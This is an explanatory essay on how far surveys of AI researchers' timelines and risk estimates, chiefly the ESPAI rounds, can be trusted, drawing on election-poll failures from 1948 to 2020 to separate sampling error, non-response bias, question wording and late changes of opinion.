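# How far surveys of AI researchers' timelines and risk views can be trusted before a key decision

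## What these surveys measure and how they can go wrong

Surveys of AI researchers ask when AI will reach a given level of ability and how much harm it may do. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) counted 19 surveys on when human-level AI will arrive, the earliest from 1972. A much-cited series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. People tend to cite its figures when a company or government has to decide how fast to proceed with AI. How far the figures can be trusted for such a decision depends partly on ordinary polling problems and partly on the unusual nature of the questions.

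### The questions

ESPAI asks about dates in two forms. The fixed-probabilities form asks respondents how many years it will take for an event to become 10, 50 and 90 percent likely. The fixed-years form asks how likely the event is by each of three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, reports that each respondent received one form at random. The event is most often high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A similar question on full automation of labor (FAOL) applies the same test to every occupation.

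Respondents answer the questions about risk with only a probability. Grace, who leads the survey, lists three versions of the question in *FAQ*, an account of the survey's method. One covers the chance that AI advances ever cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another narrows the cause to people's inability to control advanced systems, and the last sets a limit of 100 years. Grace concedes that nobody can tell from the answers how much of the probability is for literal extinction.

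The headline figure for a risk question is usually the median, the middle answer when all the answers are ranked from lowest to highest. A median of 10 percent could mean that every researcher answered 10 percent or that the field is badly split. The answers from December 2024 look more like a split. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the median was 10 percent, but a quarter of respondents put the chance at 1 percent or less and a quarter at 25 percent or more. The mean was higher than the median, at 18.3 percent according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), because a minority of very high answers raises the mean but not the median.

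Dates need more processing. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs of year and probability, average the curves, and report the year in which the averaged curve crosses 50 percent. The usual summary of the 2023 round, "Researchers expect HLMI in 2047", is imprecise because the averaged curve gives a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 10 percent chance by 2027.

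### Whose opinion

A survey's population is the group whose opinion it is meant to describe, and its sample is the part of that group that answers. The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. ESPAI's population is people who publish at a handful of top AI venues. In 2023 that was about 20,000 people, and about 15 percent of them responded.

Other surveys draw on different groups. Safety specialists, whose job is to reduce the dangers of AI, make up at most about a tenth of ESPAI's respondents, according to Grace, since only 10.3 percent reported a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Staff of the frontier companies, which build the strongest models, are probably underrepresented in ESPAI because, as Portfolio reports, those firms now publish less at the venues that supply the invitation list. Other projects approach such staff directly.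 The nonprofit Palisade Research filmed interviews with current and former employees, but it found them largely through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Some surveys use mixed panels. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel, known as LEAP, of computer scientists, economists and technologists, and CFR, the American foreign-policy institute, surveyed 350 experts on AI's future.

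These groups overlap only in part. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind who publishes at conferences could belong to all of them, but most ESPAI respondents could not. The choice of group can matter more than anything else about a survey. When the organizers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard University asked their audience a lightly reworded ESPAI question, the median answer was about 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap largely to the audience's self-selection, though the answer format also differed and the surveys were more than two years apart.

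A newspaper reader in September 2026 could have seen the figure of 10 percent in three estimates, but these came from different people and concerned different events, so they do not confirm one another. The ESPAI median was 10 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment at any time. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. More than 270 experts gave a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe within five years without further safeguards. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes such a catastrophe as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses.

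### Decisions with a date

Here, a key decision is one that is made on a particular day, is hard to undo, and has expert opinion among its stated reasons. A company may have to decide whether to release a model. In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026). A legislature may have to vote on a bill. Members of both parties in the US Congress had bills to regulate AI that autumn, though none looked likely to advance before the midterm elections. Governments may have to negotiate a slowdown with one another, which one expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

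The same survey is more useful for some of these decisions than for others. A company that needs to know about one model this month gets little help from an estimate for mid-century. A legislature can use a broad estimate but needs it to hold through months of drafting. For negotiators, differences between countries may matter more than the overall figure. Even a perfect survey would leave much undecided. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), treats forecasts as one input alongside values, constraints and tolerance for risk, so two people who accept the same forecast may reasonably act differently.

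### Reporting an opinion correctly, and being right

A survey can report researchers' opinion accurately even if that opinion is wrong. An accurate election poll comes close to predicting the result, because the votes it tries to measure decide the result. Researchers' opinion does not decide when HLMI arrives, so measuring it accurately does not make the researchers' forecasts any more likely to be right.

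Grace and colleagues call their respondents "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". Sarma and colleagues add that the field has no resolved forecasts with which to check calibration, that is, whether events rated at 10 percent happen about one time in ten. A few survey answers are starting to look testable, though. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint on the 2023 survey, reported that researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. By September 2026, the Los Angeles Times was reporting that people were already using AI to answer mathematical problems that had been unsolved for decades. One early result cannot refute a forecast of even odds, but this forecast looks decades too slow, even though the survey may have accurately recorded what researchers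 thought in 2023.

Short-range forecasts are easier to score, but a good score over one year does not show whose long-range forecast to believe. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, among people who registered predictions for 2025, the median forecast was about right on benchmark scores, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later.

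Grace's defense of the surveys rests mainly on the first question. People have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and a survey can refute that claim even if every probability in it is a poor guide to the future. Grace also argues that policy always relies on somebody's guess, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. This seems right, but it supports a modest use of the figures. An accurate survey is enough to show that many researchers take the risk seriously, but concluding that the risk is 10 percent also requires the researchers to be right.

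### Four errors in one figure

Take the first question alone. Suppose that a survey publishes a figure F, and let D be the figure that would describe the whole population's real opinion on the day of the decision. The difference between them is a sum:

F − D = sampling error + non-response bias + question-wording error + change of opinion since fieldwork

Fieldwork is the period in which respondents give their answers. The sum is exact because each term covers one step from F to D. The first step goes from the people who happened to answer to everyone who would have been willing to, the second from that group to the whole population, the third from the population's answer to its belief, and the fourth from its belief during fieldwork to its belief on the day of the decision.

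- Sampling error is the luck of the draw. A pollster picks 100 names at random from an evenly divided field, and 58 of them happen to be pessimists.
- Non-response bias arises when people who answer hold different views from people who do not. Worried researchers open an email about the future of AI, and unworried ones delete it.
- Question-wording error, or a framing effect, is a difference that the wording or format produces without any difference in belief. In 2023 the fixed-probabilities form put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the fixed-years form put it 34 years away.
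- Change of opinion since fieldwork, which pollsters call late swing, is real movement that the survey came too early to catch. A researcher who wrote 5 percent in December 2024 might have written 15 percent in September 2026, when AI Impacts published the results.

The terms can have opposite signs and cancel, so a figure may be right by accident. Wording is the most difficult term, because the sum assumes that a belief exists independently of the question. If changing the format moves the answer by 17 years, many respondents may have no settled date in mind. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate and weight the two equally. The question's wording can also be lost when results are reported. The LEAP report first presented one result as the probability of rapid AI progress, although the question had asked what share of panelists would later judge that the rapid scenario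 fitted best. The text was corrected after criticism, according to a discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

A larger sample reduces only sampling error. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, illustrate this with a *New York Times*/Siena College election poll of 1,532 voters, for which the pollsters had called more than 113,000. The usual formula gave a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. Dominitz and Manski instead calculated a "total margin of error", which adds the worst possible bias to the sampling error. When they assumed nothing about the people who had not responded, it was 49.3 points, and it would stay there with an unlimited number of respondents at the same response rate. If between 30 and 70 percent of the nonrespondents favored the Republican, it would fall to 19.7. Few people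 would take the worst case literally, but it shows how much a poll's apparent precision depends on an assumption about people who did not respond. Getting more of the same invitees to answer, unlike inviting more people, can reduce the bias.

### The margin of error

The margin that newspapers print covers sampling error and nothing else. For a percentage p among n respondents, the standard 95 percent margin is

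1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

The margin of error for a share p in a random sample of n people is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The square root is the typical distance between the sample's share and the population's, and about 95 of every 100 samples fall within 1.96 times that distance. Pollsters normally quote the margin for p = 0.5, where it is widest. With n = 100, it is 1.96 × √(0.25/100), or 9.8 percentage points. With n = 2,778, the number of respondents to the 2023 ESPAI, it is 1.9 points, which is about five times narrower for a sample nearly 28 times as large. The margin is a little narrower still when the sample includes a large part of a small population.

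News outlets report on polls near the smaller of those sizes. The publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 22.3 percent of them thought artificial general intelligence already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The formula gives a margin of error of 8 points either way, so the share in the field could be anywhere from 14 to 30 percent, even without the other three errors.

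Even in a large survey, the margin of error depends on how many people answered the particular question. ESPAI puts many of its questions to only some of its respondents. In 2023, each of 39 questions about specific tasks went to around 250 people, which means a margin of about 6 points. The formula applies to percentages, not medians. A rough equivalent for a median is a range within the ordered answers. With 100 respondents, the population's median probably lies between the 40th answer and the 60th. A narrow margin also doesn't mean that respondents agree. Grace and colleagues warn that the confidence band around their forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people had answered, and that the predictions themselves had not converged.

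AAPOR, the American pollsters' association, raises a more basic objection in its guidance *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023). The margin holds only where every member of the population has a known chance of selection, and no measurable margin exists for all the errors together. ESPAI's organisers write to every author they can reach, and the results depend on who replies, so 1.9 points is better read as roughly the least error to allow for. Election polls give some idea of the rest. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, by Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, compared 4,221 late polls with the results and found errors about twice as large as the stated margins implied. Andrew Gelman, one of the paper's four authors, agreed in a comment under *Survey Statistics* (2026) that doubling the margin is not a general principle. Bias does not scale with sample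 size, and a small, careful survey is often more accurate than a huge one that anybody can join.

### Following opinion over time

Late swing is the one error that a second survey can measure directly, if it has the right design. ESPAI is a repeated cross-section, meaning that AI Impacts draws a new sample each time it runs the survey. LEAP is a panel, which questions the same people at intervals. If 30 researchers in 100 bring their date forward and 30 push theirs back by as much, a cross-section will show no net change, while a panel will show that 60 people changed their minds. A cross-section can also show movement when nobody has changed their mind, because newcomers have joined the field or different people have replied. But panel members drop out, the field changes around those who stay, and answering the same questions repeatedly may itself affect the answers.

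In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed newly invited authors and also recontacted the 352 people who had answered in 2016. The new group gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2060, close to the 2058 estimate from the 2016 survey. Zhang and colleagues could match 49 of the recontacted people to their earlier answers, and that group's estimate had moved from 2062 to 2076. The group is too small for the shift to be statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that individuals grew more doubtful while the field as a whole stood still. The two groups also answered different questions. New respondents were asked about machines that could do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks, and returning respondents about machines that could do all of them.

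## Election polls: telling a late change of mind from a biased sample

When an election poll misses, the pollster often says that voters changed their minds after the last interview. This explanation is attractive because it would mean the poll was right when it was taken. It can be tested because polls can be compared with the election result. If voters moved late, polls from the last days should have smaller errors than earlier ones, and people who decided in the last week should have voted differently from everyone else. If the sample was biased, the error should be about the same in early and late polls, and it should remain when the pollster re-interviews the same people after the vote.

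### 1948: polls that stopped early

In the US presidential election of 1948, three national pollsters expected the Republican, Thomas Dewey, to beat President Harry Truman. Elmo Roper's firm predicted a Dewey win on September 7, eight weeks before the vote, and saw no point in continuing to poll. The pollster Burns Roper later recalled the thinking "that nothing ever happened after September" (Los Angeles Times, *Ever Since Dewey Won, Political Public Opinion Polls Have Proliferated*). George Gallup and Archibald Crossley stopped polling in October (Fortune, 2024). Gallup had written in a guide to polling published in 1948 that pollsters usually insist on working almost up to election day (reprinted in The Nation, *Media Misses Mark on Truman’s Election*).

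Truman beat Dewey by 50 percent to 45 in 1948. Random Services' *The 1948 Presidential Election Polls* lists final polls that put Dewey ahead by 5 points (Crossley), 6 points (Gallup) and 15 points (Roper), so they missed the margin by 10, 11 and 20 points. Roper stopped polling first and had the largest error, which is consistent with a late swing to Truman, but three polls are too few to establish one.

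The day after the election, Gallup blamed his poll's error on late shifts among voters. Time reported his view that Truman had won back votes from Henry Wallace, a third-party candidate, and had picked up many undecided voters. Votes won back from Wallace can't explain much of the error, because the minor candidates together had 6 percent in Gallup's poll and 5 percent at the election. Undecided voters could explain the rest only if they made up about a tenth of the electorate and nearly all chose Truman. Some Dewey supporters may also have switched.

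The other possible cause was a biased sample. All three firms used quota sampling, in which interviewers look for set numbers of people in categories such as men or city dwellers. Gallup had overstated the Republican vote in each of the previous three presidential elections, according to The Spokesman-Review, and a swing in the last weeks of 1948 cannot explain those earlier errors. A national study of opinion on foreign affairs by the University of Michigan's Institute for Social Research had shown a race too close to call. The researchers used questionnaires before and after the election, but the American National Election Studies' *1948 Time Series Study* contains only 662 cases, so each candidate's share has a margin of error of almost 4 points.

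The Social Science Research Council, which represented American social scientists, appointed a committee within days. Lusinchi, a historian of the episode, argues that the committee played down the dispute over quotas because social scientists were then trying to win a place in the planned National Science Foundation. *The pre-election polls of 1948* (Mosteller, 1949) set out the full analysis. The New York Times had already reported the verdict under the headline "Poll Errors Laid to Poor Judgment", which could cover both the early stop and the choice of sample. Because there were so few interviews from the end of the campaign, investigators had little evidence for separating the effects of the two.

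### 2015: the same voters, asked twice

British pollsters did the fieldwork for their final 2015 polls between May 3 and May 6, and the country voted on May 7. On average the polls put the Conservatives and Labour level at 34 percent, but the Conservatives won by 6.6 points. Late swing had strong precedent as an explanation, since an inquiry into the 1970 polls had blamed it for almost the whole error and another had given it a prominent part in the 1992 error.

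Sturgis, Baker and colleagues (2016), in *Report of the Inquiry into the 2015 British general election opinion polls*, first checked whether Conservative support rose between each company's last two polls, as it should have if voters were already moving to the party. It rose by a point at one company, fell by a point at five and stayed the same at the others. This is weak evidence against a late change of mind, because those who switched could all have done so on the last day.

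A recontact survey gives a more direct test. Before the election, the pollster records how each person intends to vote. Afterwards the pollster asks the same people how they did vote, and matches the two answers person by person. This gives two figures for the lead among the same people, one from their intentions and one from their reported votes, and the poll's miss splits into two parts:

actual lead − intended lead = (reported lead − intended lead) + (actual lead − reported lead)

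The first bracket is the change within the sample between the poll and the vote. The second is the error that remains after the same people have voted, so a late change of mind cannot explain it.

Five companies had run recontact surveys, with between 1,477 and 6,712 respondents each. The average movement toward the Conservatives was 1.8 points, or 0.6 when larger surveys were given more weight. When Sturgis and colleagues kept only people from the final polls, the average was 0.4 points away from the Conservatives. They concluded that late swing explained at most about one point of the polling error. Even when asked after the election how they had voted, the polls' respondents reported nothing close to the actual Conservative lead, so the error came mainly from who was in the samples.

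The British Election Study and the British Social Attitudes survey support this. Their interviewers visited randomly chosen addresses repeatedly, got answers from 56 and 51 percent of the people selected, and found Conservative leads of 7 and 6 points. When Sturgis and colleagues kept only the people reached on the first visit, the 6-point Conservative lead in the Social Attitudes survey became an 8-point Labour lead, even after the usual weighting (counting some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population's age, sex and so on). They meant this as an illustration, not as proof of what had happened in the polls, but it shows how far people who answer quickly can differ from the rest.

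One pollster, Survation, continued to argue for late swing. Its unpublished telephone poll from the eve of the election showed a Conservative lead of six points. But its interviewers made all the calls between 3 p.m. and 9 p.m. on one day, and Sturgis and colleagues thought the result was more likely due to luck, or to the kind of person who was free to talk in those six hours, than to late swing.

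### 2016: real movement in the last week

National polls for the 2016 US presidential election were accurate. They put Hillary Clinton 3.2 points ahead of Donald Trump, and she won the popular vote by 2.1. But state results decide the presidency, and Trump narrowly won Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, where polls had shown Clinton ahead. A committee appointed by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) found that, in closely fought states, polls from the last 13 days of the campaign misjudged the gap between the candidates by an average of 2.7 to 3.9 points, depending on how pollsters had reached people.

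The committee's main evidence on timing came from the exit poll, which asked voters when they had made up their minds. *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2023) estimates the effect of late deciders by multiplying their share of the vote by the difference between their margin and everyone else's. In Wisconsin, 14 percent of voters decided in the final week and favored Trump by 29 points, while the rest favored Clinton by 2. That gives 0.14 × (29 + 2), or 4.3 points, in a state that Trump won by 0.8. The same calculation gives 2.3 points in Pennsylvania, 2.0 in Florida and 1.4 in Michigan, but only 0.8 nationally. Kennedy and colleagues concluded that real change in the last week was one cause of the polling error. The figures depend on voters remembering correctly when they decided, and Kennedy acknowledged to the Pew Research Center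 that the data had limits.

In the week after the election, Pew also re-interviewed 1,254 voters it had polled in August or October. About 11 percent reported a vote that did not match their earlier answer, which is normal. Such people usually split almost evenly between the parties, but this time they favored Trump by 16 points, with a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way because there were only 135 of them. Among all 1,254 voters, Clinton's lead fell from 6 points to 4, so changed answers account for about half of the gap between that 6-point lead and her actual lead of 2. Some of that change could have happened in September.

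Kennedy and colleagues also found that many state polls had biased samples. College graduates are more likely to answer polls and were more likely to support Clinton, and many state pollsters had not adjusted for this. Late swing was therefore only one cause of the 2016 polling error.

It was harder to find out why voters had changed their minds. In the average of five tracking polls, Clinton's support had begun to slip by October 24 or 25. Each published figure covered several earlier days of interviews, so Kennedy and colleagues thought the slide might have begun on October 22 or 23. Many people blamed the FBI director's announcement that the bureau would review new evidence about Clinton's emails, but he didn't make it until October 28.

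### 2020: late swing ruled out

Four years later the polls again understated Trump's support, and by more. In national polls from the last two weeks, Joe Biden's lead was too large by 3.9 points on average, and the overall error was the largest in 40 years. Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues (2022), in *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling*, found about the same error in polls from the last two weeks, the last week and the last three days. If voters had been moving toward Trump during that time, the error should have been smaller in the latest polls.

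There were also too few late deciders to matter. Many people had voted early because of the pandemic, and only about 5 percent of voters decided in the final week. Nationally, late deciders favored Trump by 12 or 16 points (the report gives both figures), but even a 16-point lead among 5 percent of voters shifts the result by only 0.8 points. In most of the key states they favored Biden. Wisconsin was an exception, but late deciders there added less than 0.2 points to Trump's margin, while the polls were off by 8 points.

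Clinton and colleagues also ruled out missing education weights, the sampling fault from 2016, because 92 percent of the state polls whose methods they could check had adjusted for education. They suspected that Trump's strongest supporters had refused to take part, so even the Republicans in the samples were unusually favorable to Biden. They could not prove it, because nobody knew how the people who refused had voted. This possibility also makes the explanation of the 2016 error a little less certain. If a similar group was already avoiding pollsters then, its absence may have caused some of the error that looked like the result of late movement or missing education weights.

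### How a recontact survey can mislead

People who answer both surveys are a selected group. Suppose 100 of 1,000 respondents change their minds, and half of those 100 answer the second survey, compared with 80 percent of the others. Of the 770 people who answer the second survey, 50 have changed their minds, so the pollster measures a rate of 6.5 percent instead of 10. Sturgis and colleagues corrected for dropout by giving more weight to people who resembled the dropouts. That works for characteristics the pollster has recorded, such as age or first voting intention, but not for the change of mind, which the pollster can't observe in people who dropped out.

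The answers may also be untrue. A voter who hides support for a candidate before the election and admits it afterwards looks the same in the data as one who switched. Kennedy and colleagues looked for hidden Trump supporters by comparing polls with live interviewers, where people might be embarrassed to admit their support, with polls that people filled in alone online. Trump's support was no lower with live interviewers, which is evidence against hidden support but doesn't rule it out. Some people also falsely claim after an election that they voted for the winner.

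Both kinds of false answer would have exaggerated the swing to the Conservatives in 2015, yet the recontact surveys found hardly any swing. That makes the British result fairly strong, unless people who switched were especially likely to drop out of the surveys. In 2016 the same errors would have exaggerated the swing to Trump that Pew found, so its result deserves more caution.

Estimates of late swing also depend on which changes are counted. About half of the individual changes in the British recontact surveys came from people who had first said they didn't know or had refused to name a party, and Sturgis and colleagues counted these as possible late swing. The inquiry into the 1992 polls had also included people who said they would vote and then stayed at home, so the two inquiries' estimates do not measure quite the same thing.

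### From voters to researchers

The method also works for surveys of AI researchers, and panels of AI experts use it routinely. But it can give only the first bracket of the sum, because the second requires a true result, and the opinions of all researchers are never revealed as votes are in an election. Clinton and colleagues could not identify the cause of the 2020 error even with certified votes to check against, and with researchers nobody can measure even the size of the error.

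The best substitute is probably the British one, a smaller random sample that interviewers pursue much harder. Unlike election pollsters, organizers work from a list of names with publication records, so they can at least compare the records of researchers who answer with those of researchers who don't.

The small size of the field is a bigger problem. A survey that recontacted respondents to the 2023 ESPAI would have started with fewer than 3,000 people, and with only a fraction of them on many questions, before anyone dropped out. The 2019 follow-up matched only 49 people, whereas Pew had 135 inconsistent voters and that was barely enough.

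Survey questions about AI are also harder to answer consistently than election polls, in which voters choose among a few candidates and eventually cast a vote. A researcher whose estimate rises from one year to the next may have learned something, or may have put a different number on the same vague worry. Organizers could estimate how much of the change is noise by asking some respondents again after two weeks without major AI news, then comparing the shift in their answers with the shift over a longer period.

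Researchers are also more likely to have really changed their minds than British voters were in 2015, because more time passes after they answer. The British pollsters finished their interviews within four days of the vote, while the latest ESPAI answers were already 21 months old on publication. A new survey will provide more recent answers, but it will have the same bias if the same kinds of researchers ignore every invitation.

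## The 2022 and 2023 surveys, before and after ChatGPT

AI Impacts ran one round of ESPAI in the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and another in October 2023. The year by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2060 in the first round to 2047 in the second. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts surveyed a different sample in each round, so we can't compare the same people's answers over time, the test that settled the British case of 2015. To show that opinion really changed, we have to compare the two samples and rule out other explanations for the difference.

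### Two rounds and a baseline

The organizers of the 2022 survey listed everyone who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and split the names at random with another survey team. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that they contacted about 4,271 people between June 12 and August 3, and 738 replied. In 2023 they used the whole list instead of splitting it, and added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 20,066 email addresses and 2,778 respondents, with the survey closing on October 24. The baseline for both is the 2016 survey, which had 352 respondents and nearly all the same questions.

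Grace and colleagues report these forecasts from the respondents who got each question:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People answering on HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| 10 percent chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50 percent chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| People answering on FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |
| 10 percent chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50 percent chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

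The 2016 counts include answers that later cleaning might have removed. Grace and colleagues also give 2136 as the 2016 survey's date for full automation of labor (FAOL).

The 10 percent row for HLMI changed less than the 50 percent row. It moved two years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and was still later than in 2016. Someone who has to prepare for an early arrival cares more about the 10 percent row than the midpoint, and so would have had little reason to change plans.

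A change in the forecast date is also easy to confuse with a change in the wait, which gets a year shorter every year even if nobody changes their mind about the date. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) described the forecast as about eight years shorter than in 2016 because the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but the date had barely moved. The 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is in the date itself, so the passage of time doesn't explain it.

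### Two ways of asking for a date

Half the respondents got the fixed-probabilities form and half got the fixed-years form. For HLMI, the fixed-years form asked about 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. The 40 should have been 50, as it was for other events, but an earlier survey had used 40 by mistake, and the organizers kept it so the rounds would stay comparable.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the unprocessed answers from 2023. On the fixed-probabilities form, the median answers for a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of HLMI were 5, 20 and 50 years. On the fixed-years form, the median answers were a 10 percent chance within 10 years, 30 percent within 20 and 50 percent within 40. A 50 percent chance of HLMI is therefore 20 years away on the first form and 40 on the second. Because AI Impacts assigned the forms at random, the two groups should have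 held similar beliefs.

The effect also appears in forecasts about nearer, more concrete events. The median respondent on the fixed-years form gave the job of retail salesperson an even chance of being fully automated by 2043. On the other form, only about 15 percent of respondents put the even chance at 2043 or later.

One possible reason is that respondents start from a different point with each form of the question. Someone who reads "50 percent" has to accept that the event will become likely and then find a year for it, while someone who reads "10 years" can start from the present, where the event hasn't happened, and adjust upward. The surveys were not designed to test this guess.

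### From three answers to a curve

To combine the two forms, the analysts need a probability for every year from every respondent, and they have only three points each. They fill in the rest with a gamma curve, a standard curve that starts at zero and climbs toward 100 percent:

F(t) = 1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ) × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

Here F(t) is the probability that the event has happened within t years. k sets the curve's shape, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100 percent. For each respondent, a program searches for the k and θ that minimize the sum of squared errors, (p − F(t))², over the three answers.

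A respondent who gives the three median answers puts the probability at 10 percent within 5 years, 50 percent within 20 and 90 percent within 50. A curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 has values of 10, 50 and 88 percent at those points. The squared errors sum to about 0.0003, so no other values of k and θ could fit much better. The curve also gives probabilities for years the respondent never mentioned, such as 24 percent within 10 years and 81 percent within 40. The medians on the fixed-years form were 10 and 50 percent for the same periods, so fitting a curve does not narrow the gap between the formats.

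This example fits well because the answers suit a gamma curve. The curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. Adamczewski shows one respondent who thought an event 90 percent likely within 150 years, but whose fitted curve put it at 99.98 percent. This happens because the fitting method uses squared errors, which count a ten-point error near certainty as no worse than one near even odds, although the first is a far bigger change in belief. More than 15 percent of the fits were extremely poor. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that pass through all three answers, the combined forecast hardly changed, so the bad fits misrepresent some individuals but do not explain the headline date.

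### Averaging the curves

How analysts combine the curves matters much more. Grace and colleagues average them, so their date for a 50 percent chance of HLMI can differ from the median respondent's. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by some year at 5, 20 and 95 percent, the mean is 40 percent and the median is 20.

Adamczewski reworked the 2023 data using the median instead of the mean. He also pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, on the ground that they are two wordings of one question. His results, beside those of the original method, are:

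| Method | 20 percent chance | 50 percent chance | 80 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI alone, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL alone, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Using the original method, he puts an even chance of FAOL at 2110, six years earlier than the published figure. The 2843 figure is so late because some respondents think full automation will take many centuries or never happen. Their answers lower the mean probability even for very distant years, but have little effect on a median.

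The same answers can therefore put the date for an even chance at either 2047 or 2073, a gap of 26 years, which is twice the shift between the two surveys. Treating 2073 as a correction would be wrong, though, because Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling the questions is an improvement and very low confidence that using the median is. He chose the median partly because it gives the same result whether one combines probabilities at each year or years at each probability. He reworked only the 2023 survey, so his method gives no date from the 2022 survey to compare with 2073.

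Adamczewski's firmest recommendation is about how to report disagreement among respondents. In the pooled data, the middle half of respondents gave chances from 1 to 60 percent for automation by 2048. For full automation of labor by 2080 or 2100, the answers cluster near zero and near certainty, so an average of about 50 percent would match almost no one's answer. He would rather people report the years for 20 and 80 percent probability than a single middle year.

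### Sixty-nine years between two wordings

In the published 2023 results, the estimated chance of HLMI reaches 50% in 2047, while the chance of full automation of labor reaches 50% only in 2116. Taken literally, the definitions give little reason for this 69-year gap. An occupation is either a complex task or a set of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Both definitions also include an instruction to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

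Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but the two sets of questions differ in more than the word "occupation". The HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the FAOL question does not. Before they reach FAOL, respondents estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they expect to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just been thinking about surgeons may well give a later date for all jobs. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues add two possibilities from their trial interviews. People may picture physical work when they think of jobs but not tasks, or they may answer about adoption despite being told to consider feasibility.

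A separate set of questions gives a rough check. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. An area that covered a quarter of the distance in five years would need another 15 at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24-year wait for HLMI than to the 93-year wait for FAOL. This is weak support for the earlier date, because reaching human level in one research area is much less than being able to do every task.

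Readers mostly see only one of the two dates. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 preprint. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, of which six gave only HLMI and one gave both. A policymaker who knows the survey only through such articles learns that researchers expect human-level AI by mid-century, but not that their answers to a similar question put it in the next century.

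### How much of the 13 years was a change of mind

Chance can't explain the shift in the HLMI date. Grace and colleagues tested it among people who had received the fixed-probabilities form, using trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme answers at both ends. The date by which respondents gave HLMI an even chance was 12.5 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey (95 percent interval 7.6 to 17.4 years). For FAOL, it was 37.5 years earlier (13 to 62 years). It is clear that both dates moved earlier, but much less clear by how much.

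The wider pool of venues explains almost none of the change in the HLMI date between the two surveys. In the 2023 survey, the forecasts of people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML differed from those of people who had published only at the added venues by a quarter of a year for HLMI and 6.3 years for FAOL. The second group made up about 42 percent of the sample, so adding it could have moved the HLMI date by roughly 0.42 × 0.25, or a tenth of a year, and the FAOL date by roughly 0.42 × 6.3, or less than three years of its 48-year change.

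Changes in the analysis were also small. AI Impacts first published the 2022 result as 2059, and Grace and colleagues later recalculated it as 2060 after changing some code and cleaning the data more thoroughly.

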